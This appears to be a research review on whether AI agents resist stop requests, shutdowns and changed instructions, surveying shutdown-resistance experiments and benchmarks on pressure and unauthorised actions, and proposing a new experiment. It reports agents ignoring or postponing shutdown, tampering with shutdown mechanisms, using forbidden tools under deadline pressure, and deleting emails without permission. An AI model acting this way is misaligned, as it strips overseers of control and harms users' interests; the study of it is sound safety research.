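| The request is a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
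| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| Agrees to stop, but uses the postpone command | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

The first two reasons are the ones a fixed-goal agent would give. Together they cover between a quarter and a third of the non-compliant responses, or about 0.2 percent of all tests on SWE-bench, 1 percent on Terminal-Bench and 0.4 percent on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. The labels record the reasons agents stated, which may not be why they carried on. Some of the non-compliance also looks accidental. In nearly half of the labelled non-compliant responses to the plain order on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the wrong command.

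The agents that read the request as a deadline come closest to hurrying. After the token-budget warning, which told it to stop at once, Kimi wrote: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." It took an order to stop as a reason to speed up. But such responses were very rare. The published percentages imply about fifteen among more than 62,000 responses, and every one of them followed the token-budget warning. (Other agents may have rushed and received a different label.)

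The wording of that warning probably makes the mistake more likely, since an agent that has used 95 percent of its budget still has 5 percent left. Without the signature check, the warning produced the most non-compliance on both benchmarks, at 21 percent on SWE-bench and 31 percent on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 ignored or put off the warning in 70 percent of its Terminal-Bench runs. An agent that rushes because its budget is running out may be responding to a real limit rather than trying to finish before its principal can change its mind.

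Of the six requests, cancellation is the closest to an ordinary change of mind. In the main runs, it had the lowest non-compliance rate on every set: 0.5 percent on SWE-bench, 1.1 percent on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 percent on SWE-chat. The rates for the scheduler's signal were 1.0, 6.4 and 1.2 percent. That signal doesn't indicate that anyone has stopped wanting the work, and on SWE-chat, agents prioritized the task in 70 percent of the labelled responses that did not comply with it.

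We would expect deferring agents to do this, but fixed-goal agents might do it too. The cancellation notice also says that the team will not merge the changes, so an agent that wanted its fix in the final program would gain nothing by completing it. A test to distinguish the two would need a cancellation that still let the agent deliver the work.

### Whether agents resist more as they near completion

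A fixed-goal agent is likely to be harder to stop near the end of a job, because resisting is more likely to let it finish. Suppose it ignores a stop request, and at each further step there is a 20 percent chance that someone forces it to stop. It has an 80 percent chance of finishing if one step is left, but only an 11 percent chance if ten are left. The principal may also mind one more step less than ten, so ignoring a stop request late in a job can be fairly harmless.

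The results differ between the three sets. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent in the first tenth of the transcript to 1.2 percent in the last, though it was just as high shortly before the midpoint. In the first 40 percent of the transcript, no agent said it was nearly finished, and such responses were most common towards the end. That fits the prediction, but most of the increase in non-compliance came from agents that gave no reason.

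On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance with stop requests started at 4.0 percent, peaked at 4.5 percent just after the midpoint and fell to 1.9 percent in the last tenth. Much of the fall came from Qwen, whose responses showed less suspicion of the requests as its work went on. Without the suspicious responses, the rate rose from 1.1 percent at the start to about 3.5 percent just after the midpoint, then fell to 1.6 percent, so suspicion does not explain the whole pattern.

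On SWE-chat, the overall non-compliance rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 percent throughout, but DeepSeek and Kimi complied less often towards the end, and Qwen more often. Of the seven models, only DeepSeek had a clearly higher non-compliance rate at the end than at the start on all three sets. On Terminal-Bench, its rate rose from 1.0 to 8.7 percent.

The runs without a signature check fit the prediction better. Between the first and last tenths of the transcript, non-compliance rose from 2.3 to 10.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.8 to 22.9 percent on Terminal-Bench. These figures are less precise because each tenth contains only about thirty responses per model.

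None of this directly tests whether agents resist more when less work remains. Biyani and colleagues measured position by counting messages, and they caution that this count does not show how much of the work an agent has done. One agent may fix a bug in the third of twelve messages and spend the other nine checking it, while another may read code for eleven messages and write the fix in the last. Halfway through the transcript, the first agent has only checking left, but the second hasn't started the fix. A better test would insert the stop request when a known share of the work remained.

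### Noticing a request and obeying it

An agent in the middle of a task may also overlook a request to stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, asked agents to check a server's health by running several harmless commands. After the first or second command, the agent received an instruction to halt, either in the command's output or as a new message in the conversation.

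Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, never stopped in 40 trials. After the stop request, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. They always mentioned the request when it appeared in the conversation, though usually only after finishing the work, and never when it appeared in the command's output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials with the request in the output, so even the less noticeable version could get a model to stop.

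Munirathinam also tested a notice that barred automated agents when they first connected to the server. GPT-4o mini withdrew every time, although it never stopped once it had begun a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, withdrawing in 55 percent of trials at the start but halting in 80 percent partway through. The wording of the notice and the task also differed between the two experiments, so the results don't establish whether starting work makes an agent harder to stop.

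A program outside the model can make stopping more reliable. Perez explains that a model can only request that an email be sent, and another program must send it. Munirathinam had the surrounding program cut an agent off as soon as the program detected the halt message. This worked in all 120 trials across six models, which stopped on their own in only 23 percent of trials on the same task. Such a cutoff works whether or not the agent is willing to stop, but it can't reverse anything the agent did before the message arrived.

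### Interfering with a shutdown announced in advance

In both of these experiments, the agent learned of each request only when it arrived. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave the agent some notice. They had models work through a list of maths problems and, partway through, told them in a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The models could allow the shutdown and leave the list unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

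In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several sometimes interfered with being shut down. Thorstad reports that when no instruction told them to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and 2 percent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

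Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's messages. One might expect models to give instructions there more weight, since developers usually put their standing rules in the system prompt. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. In a smaller replication, BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* put an instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt and found that OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 percent of 100 runs.

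### Unclear instructions or a drive to finish

These models had instructions to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, and they could not follow both. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, argues that the models resisted because nobody had made clear which instruction took priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as compliant only if it went straight to the step that would shut it down. When warned that a shutdown might come and told to comply, it complied in 84 percent of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning included statements that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. They then told the model that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others and to keep asking for problems. Compliance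 rose to 100 percent and stayed there when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. The new instructions also worked for o3 and o4-mini.

Another version of the experiment used the earlier instructions but requested shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. A survival drive would have given them a reason to resist even then, but a wish to finish the task would not. The result also fits the hazard model, in which only unfinished work is at risk.

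The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schlatter and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that they also thought the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete tasks. Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the experiments, describes the models in *Help keep AI under human control* as resisting in order to keep pursuing their goals, and suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks.

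Palisade and Google DeepMind differ on how far clearer wording can prevent resistance. Palisade's clarified instructions had not eliminated it in every model. When Google DeepMind tried those instructions in its version of the test, they worked less well than the company's own. Rajamanoharan and Nanda took this as more evidence that models are very sensitive to wording, and warned that resistance could return in a modified test even with Google DeepMind's instructions.

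A commenter on the post argued that "ambiguity" is the wrong explanation for shutdown resistance. A model may recognise that avoiding shutdown would help with its task, but give priority to an explicit order not to. Clear wording would then hide the reasoning without removing it, and developers could not write an order against every unwanted shortcut. One reply said the experiments show only that models resist shutdown because of a task in their current instructions, not that they have a general tendency to avoid it.

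An agent that puts its task ahead of a stop request can cause trouble in delegated work because it behaves like a fixed-goal agent until the task ends, whatever it would do afterwards. Instructions that state which later messages take priority seem to work by changing what the agent treats as its task. This helps principals who know to write them, but a principal who gives an ordinary instruction, such as "convert the archive", probably won't include such a rule.

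Thorstad thinks the evidence is too weak to show that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe, and gives four reasons:

1. The maths task involved no significant harm.
2. It was a single task in a single study.
3. Most of the resistance that survived an instruction to comply came from one model, Grok 4.
4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance by clarifying the instructions.

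The first reason, like Thorstad's earlier objection about catastrophe, doesn't apply to ordinary delegated work. ShutdownMod later weakened the second by finding some non-compliance in three other settings, though at much lower rates. The third seems overstated, because its figures come from tests that put the instruction in the user's message, and models obeyed less when it was in the system prompt. In the fourth, Thorstad attributes the improvement to telling models how to shut down. But the new wording also gave shutdown precedence, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test the two changes separately.

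Both camps accept that these experiments reveal little about motives. Palisade calls most current work of this kind "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way but not when or why it does. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* gives conflicting directives as an example of a design flaw that can produce interesting behaviour without an interesting motive. Gemini's motives are also unclear because, in 89 percent of the runs where it did not comply despite the original instruction to do so, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

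### What happens before the request arrives

ShutdownMod cannot show whether agents hurry because they expect a request to stop. The work before each request is a recording, so the agent under test could not change its pace or the order of its steps. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent which manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. An agent that finished before the operator could ask would also score as fully compliant, since there would be no unfinished task in which to insert the request.

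The benchmark tests also end after one or two replies, and the software blocks any further work on the task. They therefore show that an agent tried to continue, but not how long it would have continued or how much damage it would have caused. All the goals came from the instructions, so the results provide no evidence about goals that a model might have acquired in training.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. SWE-chat averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, while both benchmarks scored above 0.9 with or without it. A separate collection of genuine transcripts from everyday use averaged 0.81, so by this measure SWE-chat seems about as realistic as could be expected. But the ratings show only how the transcripts looked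 to the two judges. Perez also points out that no study has established how often agents resist in real use.

Schlatter and colleagues' models had advance notice, so they could have responded by working faster, but the study counted interference and did not measure speed. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that its next request would shut it down and had no instruction to allow this. It went straight ahead with the request in only 7 percent of 1,000 runs. Its most notable responses in the other runs included trying to submit its answers early and saving its results. Submitting early is a clear form of hurrying, but the post gives no separate count for it. It may also have been what the user wanted, since the answers would otherwise have been lost.

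## How AI agents respond to changed instructions and time pressure

Principals often change a job without cancelling it. The archive's owner might write "leave out the legal department's files", and the agent would have to continue without them. If it converts the legal files anyway, it may have lost track of what the owner now wants, even if it looks as though it was racing to complete the original instruction.

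### Changing a web task partway through

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents adapt to changed instructions. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on simulated websites, including an online shop, a map and a discussion forum. They split each task into an opening request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. An agent that ignored the later message would get the wrong answer.

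Each agent first worked through the initial request without interruption. The researchers then replayed its actions up to the 60 percent mark, inserted the message and let the agent continue. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed the updated task within ten further actions about 50 percent of the time, and within thirty about 55 percent. It did best of the six models, all from 2025, and Mistral Large 3 did worst, at 23 percent.

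These figures don't show how much harm the interruption did, because the agents in the comparison runs never received the later message. Nobody knows how often they would have succeeded with the full request from the start. Opus probably failed some of the tasks because they were hard.

One example does show an agent working from an old instruction. A user asked for the walking and driving times to a university, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. One agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. Another changed the starting point and had the site recalculate the route before answering. The first agent gained nothing by keeping the old starting point, so carelessness explains its mistake better than loyalty to the original request.

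Zou and colleagues also designed their messages never to make earlier work useless, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent reacts when a revision would waste work it has already done.

### Withdrawn requirements that still affect the answer

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison that InterruptBench lacks. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, presents the same final task either in a single message or over a conversation in which the user replaces some details and withdraws some conditions. The researchers kept a withdrawn condition in the test only if obeying it would change the grade.

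Eight models attempted 125 tasks, including programming, mathematics and database queries. When the final task was stated directly, the models fully solved 58 to 64 percent of them. After a conversation with many changes, they fully solved 18 to 26 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59 to 18 percent.

The length of the conversation explains little of the drop in scores. In a control, the user gave the final task at the start and then spent just as many turns confirming that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734 in this control, 0.778 when the user gave the task in a single message, and 0.469 when the instructions changed during the conversation.

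Hurrying also can't explain why a model's results suffered when the user changed their mind. Only the answer after the last change counted, so the model had nothing to gain by finishing earlier. Finished work that reflects a withdrawn instruction is therefore weak evidence that an agent was trying to finish before its principal could revise the instruction.

A reminder can help separate the two explanations. An agent that has lost track should improve when told exactly what the principal now wants, but an agent with a fixed goal would still prefer the original goal. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with the model Qwen3.5-122B. Its average score was 0.367 in conversations with a moderate number of changes. The score rose to 0.467 when a separate model kept a list of current requirements, and to 0.549 when the list was known to be correct.

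Poor tracking therefore accounts for part of the loss, but even with the correct list, the score stayed well below 0.778. The old conversation was still in the model's context, including any conclusions it had drawn from requirements the user later dropped, and these may have misled it. A preference for the original instruction could also leave a gap like this, but the experiment gives no evidence of one.

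Shortening the conversation didn't reliably help. With two programs that summarise or compress an agent's history, scores were 0.354 and 0.392, close to the 0.367 without them. A summary can keep both a withdrawn value and its replacement without making clear which one applies.

It can also lose an instruction altogether, as probably happened when OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's email. A lost instruction is a weaker explanation for why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. A principal who changes an instruction can guard against both problems by writing out the whole current version and keeping it where the software won't shorten it.

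### Pressure and forbidden shortcuts

Agents may also take shortcuts when someone presses them to finish. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents tasks with two tools that could each do the job, one safe and one prohibited. The instructions spelled out the harm the prohibited tool would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the error wasn't its fault, so it had to leave the task unfinished or break the rule.

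If the agent resisted, it received up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. For time pressure, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, and the messages described worse consequences of delay and closer monitoring. Other scenarios used money, offers of power, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, or hints that nobody was watching.

Across twelve models, agents used a forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios before any pressure and 46.9 percent by the end. The rate under time pressure was 46.4 percent, similar to the other five kinds of pressure, which ranged from 42.8 to 49.0 percent. Rates varied far more between models than between types of pressure. Under time pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool 12.6 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.8 percent.

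The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent probably overstates the effect of pressure. An agent that received all twelve messages also had twelve more rounds in which to make a forbidden call, and the safe tool failed repeatedly during those rounds. Some agents might have stopped using the safe tool after twelve neutral messages too. But for some models, more than 90 percent of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, so the messages seem to have had some effect.

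The agents knew they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool, answering "no" more than 99 percent of the time when Sehwag and colleagues asked whether they were. When they used it anyway, their most common justification was that the task required it. Average use rose to 64.2 percent when the tool had a harmless name but the same warnings. The archive owner's agent might therefore be more cautious with a command called "delete originals permanently" than with one called "free up storage".

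Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found a similar effect in tasks where a user's goal conflicted with a rule. In one example, the agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". Given the same conflict without the urgent wording, the agent declined and explained that no permitted route was available.

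Under high pressure, GPT-4o followed 55 percent of the rules, down from 71 percent, while its success at the user's goal rose from 61 to 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at both. When GPT-4o was asked to check its plan for violations before acting, the share of rules it followed still fell from 71 to 53 percent.

The Tokyo comparison is the most useful for judging the effect of urgency because the conflict stayed the same and only the wording changed, but it is a single case. In the main results, Jiang and Tang combined deadlines with tasks that were impossible within the rules, so those figures don't isolate the effect of the deadlines.

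Neither study also gives agents the choice at the centre of the hazard model, between a fast plan and a slower one that works better. In PropensityBench, the safe route never succeeds, so a fixed-goal agent that cared only about finishing would use the forbidden tool even if it were certain that nobody would revise the task. The results show that agents will sometimes break a rule to finish, but not that they will do worse work to finish sooner.

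### Keeping track of time

An agent can hurry by the right amount only if it knows roughly how long its work will take and how soon it might be interrupted. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) found in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* that models are often bad at the simpler problem of meeting a deadline they have been told about.

In one experiment, two copies of a model negotiated a job offer with a time limit of four to six minutes. Each message used up as much time as it would take to say aloud, and the agents had no clock. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told the time limit only at the start, 4 percent of its negotiations ended in a deal. When it was also told the remaining time at every turn, 32 percent did. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but the agents were much more likely to accept one with the countdown.

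When the limit was a number of turns, the model reached a deal in at least 98 percent of negotiations, even with only five turns. It could therefore negotiate under a limit, but it adapted poorly when the limit was in seconds.

Repeatedly reminding the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency worked even better than the countdown, although the reminder didn't include the time left. Sehgal and colleagues later tested two other remedies. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of negotiations that ended in a deal under each remedy, compared with stating the limit once. The countdown has two figures for each model because the researchers ran it alongside each of the other remedies.

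| Model | Repeating the original limit | Telling the agent to track the time | Showing a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +7 | +12 | +28, +27 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | +4 | +34 | +21, +22 |
| GPT-5-mini | −3 | −2 | +9, +19 |

No single explanation fits all three models. GPT-5.1 seems able to estimate the time if someone tells it to. GPT-5-mini does slightly worse when it tries to. Some other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed so few deals under any condition that the test is weak evidence of how well they track time.

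An agent that expects a revision has a harder problem in that nobody tells it when the revision will come, so it has to estimate the chance from clues such as how often the owner has changed their mind before. But if the chance is the same at every step, the problem becomes easier in another way, because the agent can compare the number of steps in each plan without knowing how much time has passed. GPT-5.1's success with turn limits suggests that models might handle a risk per step better than a risk stated per hour, though the study didn't test this.

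Poor estimates would make an agent's behaviour misleading. In the hazard model's example, a fixed-goal agent switches to the fast plan when the chance of changed instructions reaches about 2.8 percent per step. If it mistook a 5 percent chance for 2 percent, it would work carefully, and its principal might wrongly conclude that it was happy to be overruled. The prompt's wording could also mislead, since an agent that read "please be quick, I may need to change this" at every turn might rush because it was asked to be quick.

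### Acting before asking

An agent can also act before its principal can say no by skipping a request for permission. If the archive agent deletes the originals without asking, the owner can object only after they are gone.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench. In their illustrative example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. Unlike the safe tool in PropensityBench, the authorised route in these tasks always worked. A simulated user could answer questions but would refuse anything outside the task.

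The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the combinations. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high effort (19.1 percent).

Agents consulted the user before completing the task in about a third of runs. They exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of those runs and 21.6 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach. Some tasks may both lead agents to ask and make the limits of their authority clearer. An agent may also ask about one action and then take another without permission.

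Two of the pressures in the benchmark relate closely to haste. In one, an old instruction still seems to apply although circumstances have changed. In the other, the authorised route takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. The main comparison combines these with other everyday pressures, such as vague wording. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority 23.5 percent of the time under everyday pressures and 17.6 percent of the time when they encountered planted malicious text. Most of the problem therefore doesn't depend on an attacker, but the combined figures don't show how often agents exceeded their authority to save steps.

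They also do not show whether agents skipped a question because they expected the user to say no. A fixed-goal agent may skip it for that reason, but another agent may skip it because it assumes the user would agree and that asking would waste time. An experimenter could distinguish the two by telling agents how often the user refuses such requests. As the stated refusal rate rose, an agent that had assumed agreement should ask more often or drop the action, while a fixed-goal agent should ask less often.

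Complaints from users suggest that acting without asking is a problem outside tests, though far from the most common one. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents mishandling delegated work, and identified 6,623 failures. In 276 of these (4.2 percent), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. In 81, the agent asked when it should have carried on.

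Another 301 complaints, or 4.5 percent, were about agents that stopped before finishing the task, which could be a sign of haste. But more than three times as many complaints, 1,017, were about agents that kept running without making progress.

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents do any of these things. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a needless question, and the search missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a sample. Hidden damage may also be missing, because a hurried conversion that spoils a few files might not produce a complaint for months. The 73 experienced users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues considered the most serious kinds of failure the hardest to notice.

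### The missing experiment

Neither these studies nor the shutdown experiments varied the stated chance of a later revision while keeping the deadline the same. There is therefore no direct evidence that AI agents work faster because they expect their principal to change its mind.

PropensityBench comes closest to testing whether agents hurry before their principal can change its mind. Some of its scenarios threaten the agent, including with replacement, and the stated risk of replacement rises from below 10 percent to more than 85 percent. Agents used the forbidden tool in 45.3 percent of these scenarios, about the same as under other kinds of pressure. But the messages combined the risk of replacement with disabled functions, closer supervision and dwindling resources. Sehwag and colleagues also measured rule-breaking rather than speed, and the agents had no slower plan that would work.

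Results about deadlines can't show whether agents hurry or lock in work before their principal can change its mind. Fixed-goal and deferring agents should both respond to a deadline, because it indicates when the principal needs the work. They should differ when the principal may change its mind. Results from InterruptBench and IntentFlux can't show how agents act before such a change either, because the agents had no warning that one was coming.

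An experiment could use the hazard model's two plans, a careful one with ten steps and a less reliable one with four. Every agent would have a deadline at step 15 and could not redo failed work. The table shows what three kinds of agent should do if the stated risk is 5 percent per step.

| What might happen | Fixed-goal agent | Deferring agent | Agent that rushes at any mention of cancellation |
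|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing interrupts the work | Careful plan | Careful plan | Careful plan |
| The owner cancels | Fast plan | Careful plan | Fast plan |
| The owner cancels, and can undo finished work until step 15 | Careful plan | Careful plan | Fast plan |
| A power cut ends the job | Fast plan | Fast plan | Careful plan |

The power cut gives no information about what the owner wants, so a deferring agent should hurry to avoid it, just as a fixed-goal agent would. If an agent hurries before a power cut but takes its time when the owner might cancel, that is good evidence that it treats a cancellation as useful information. An agent that works carefully in all four conditions fits none of these patterns, and may have ignored the risk or failed to understand it.

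The experimenter should therefore display the risk at every step, including when it is zero in the first condition, so that all the agents see reminders equally often. Asking each agent afterwards to estimate its chance of being interrupted would help identify those that misunderstood. If 20 percent of agents choose the fast plan when nothing can interrupt them and 30 percent do when the owner might cancel, about 300 runs of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

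The agent's actions are worth recording along with its choice of plan, because a test that measured only speed would miss signs of lock-in and interference. For example, an agent might keep to the careful plan but delete each folder's originals as it goes, or start ignoring the owner's messages.

Stating the risk outright could also reveal the purpose of the test. In a more natural version, each agent would first do several jobs for the same owner. Some owners would often change their instructions and others never would, and the experimenter would compare how the agents handled an identical final job. This is closer to how an agent would learn about a real principal, but an agent whose owner keeps changing their mind may also learn that careful work tends to be wasted, and cut corners for that reason alone. The condition in which the owner can undo the work until a fixed step would also help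 distinguish these motives, because an agent that is only trying to save effort would still cut corners, while one trying to finish before the owner changes their mind would have no reason to.
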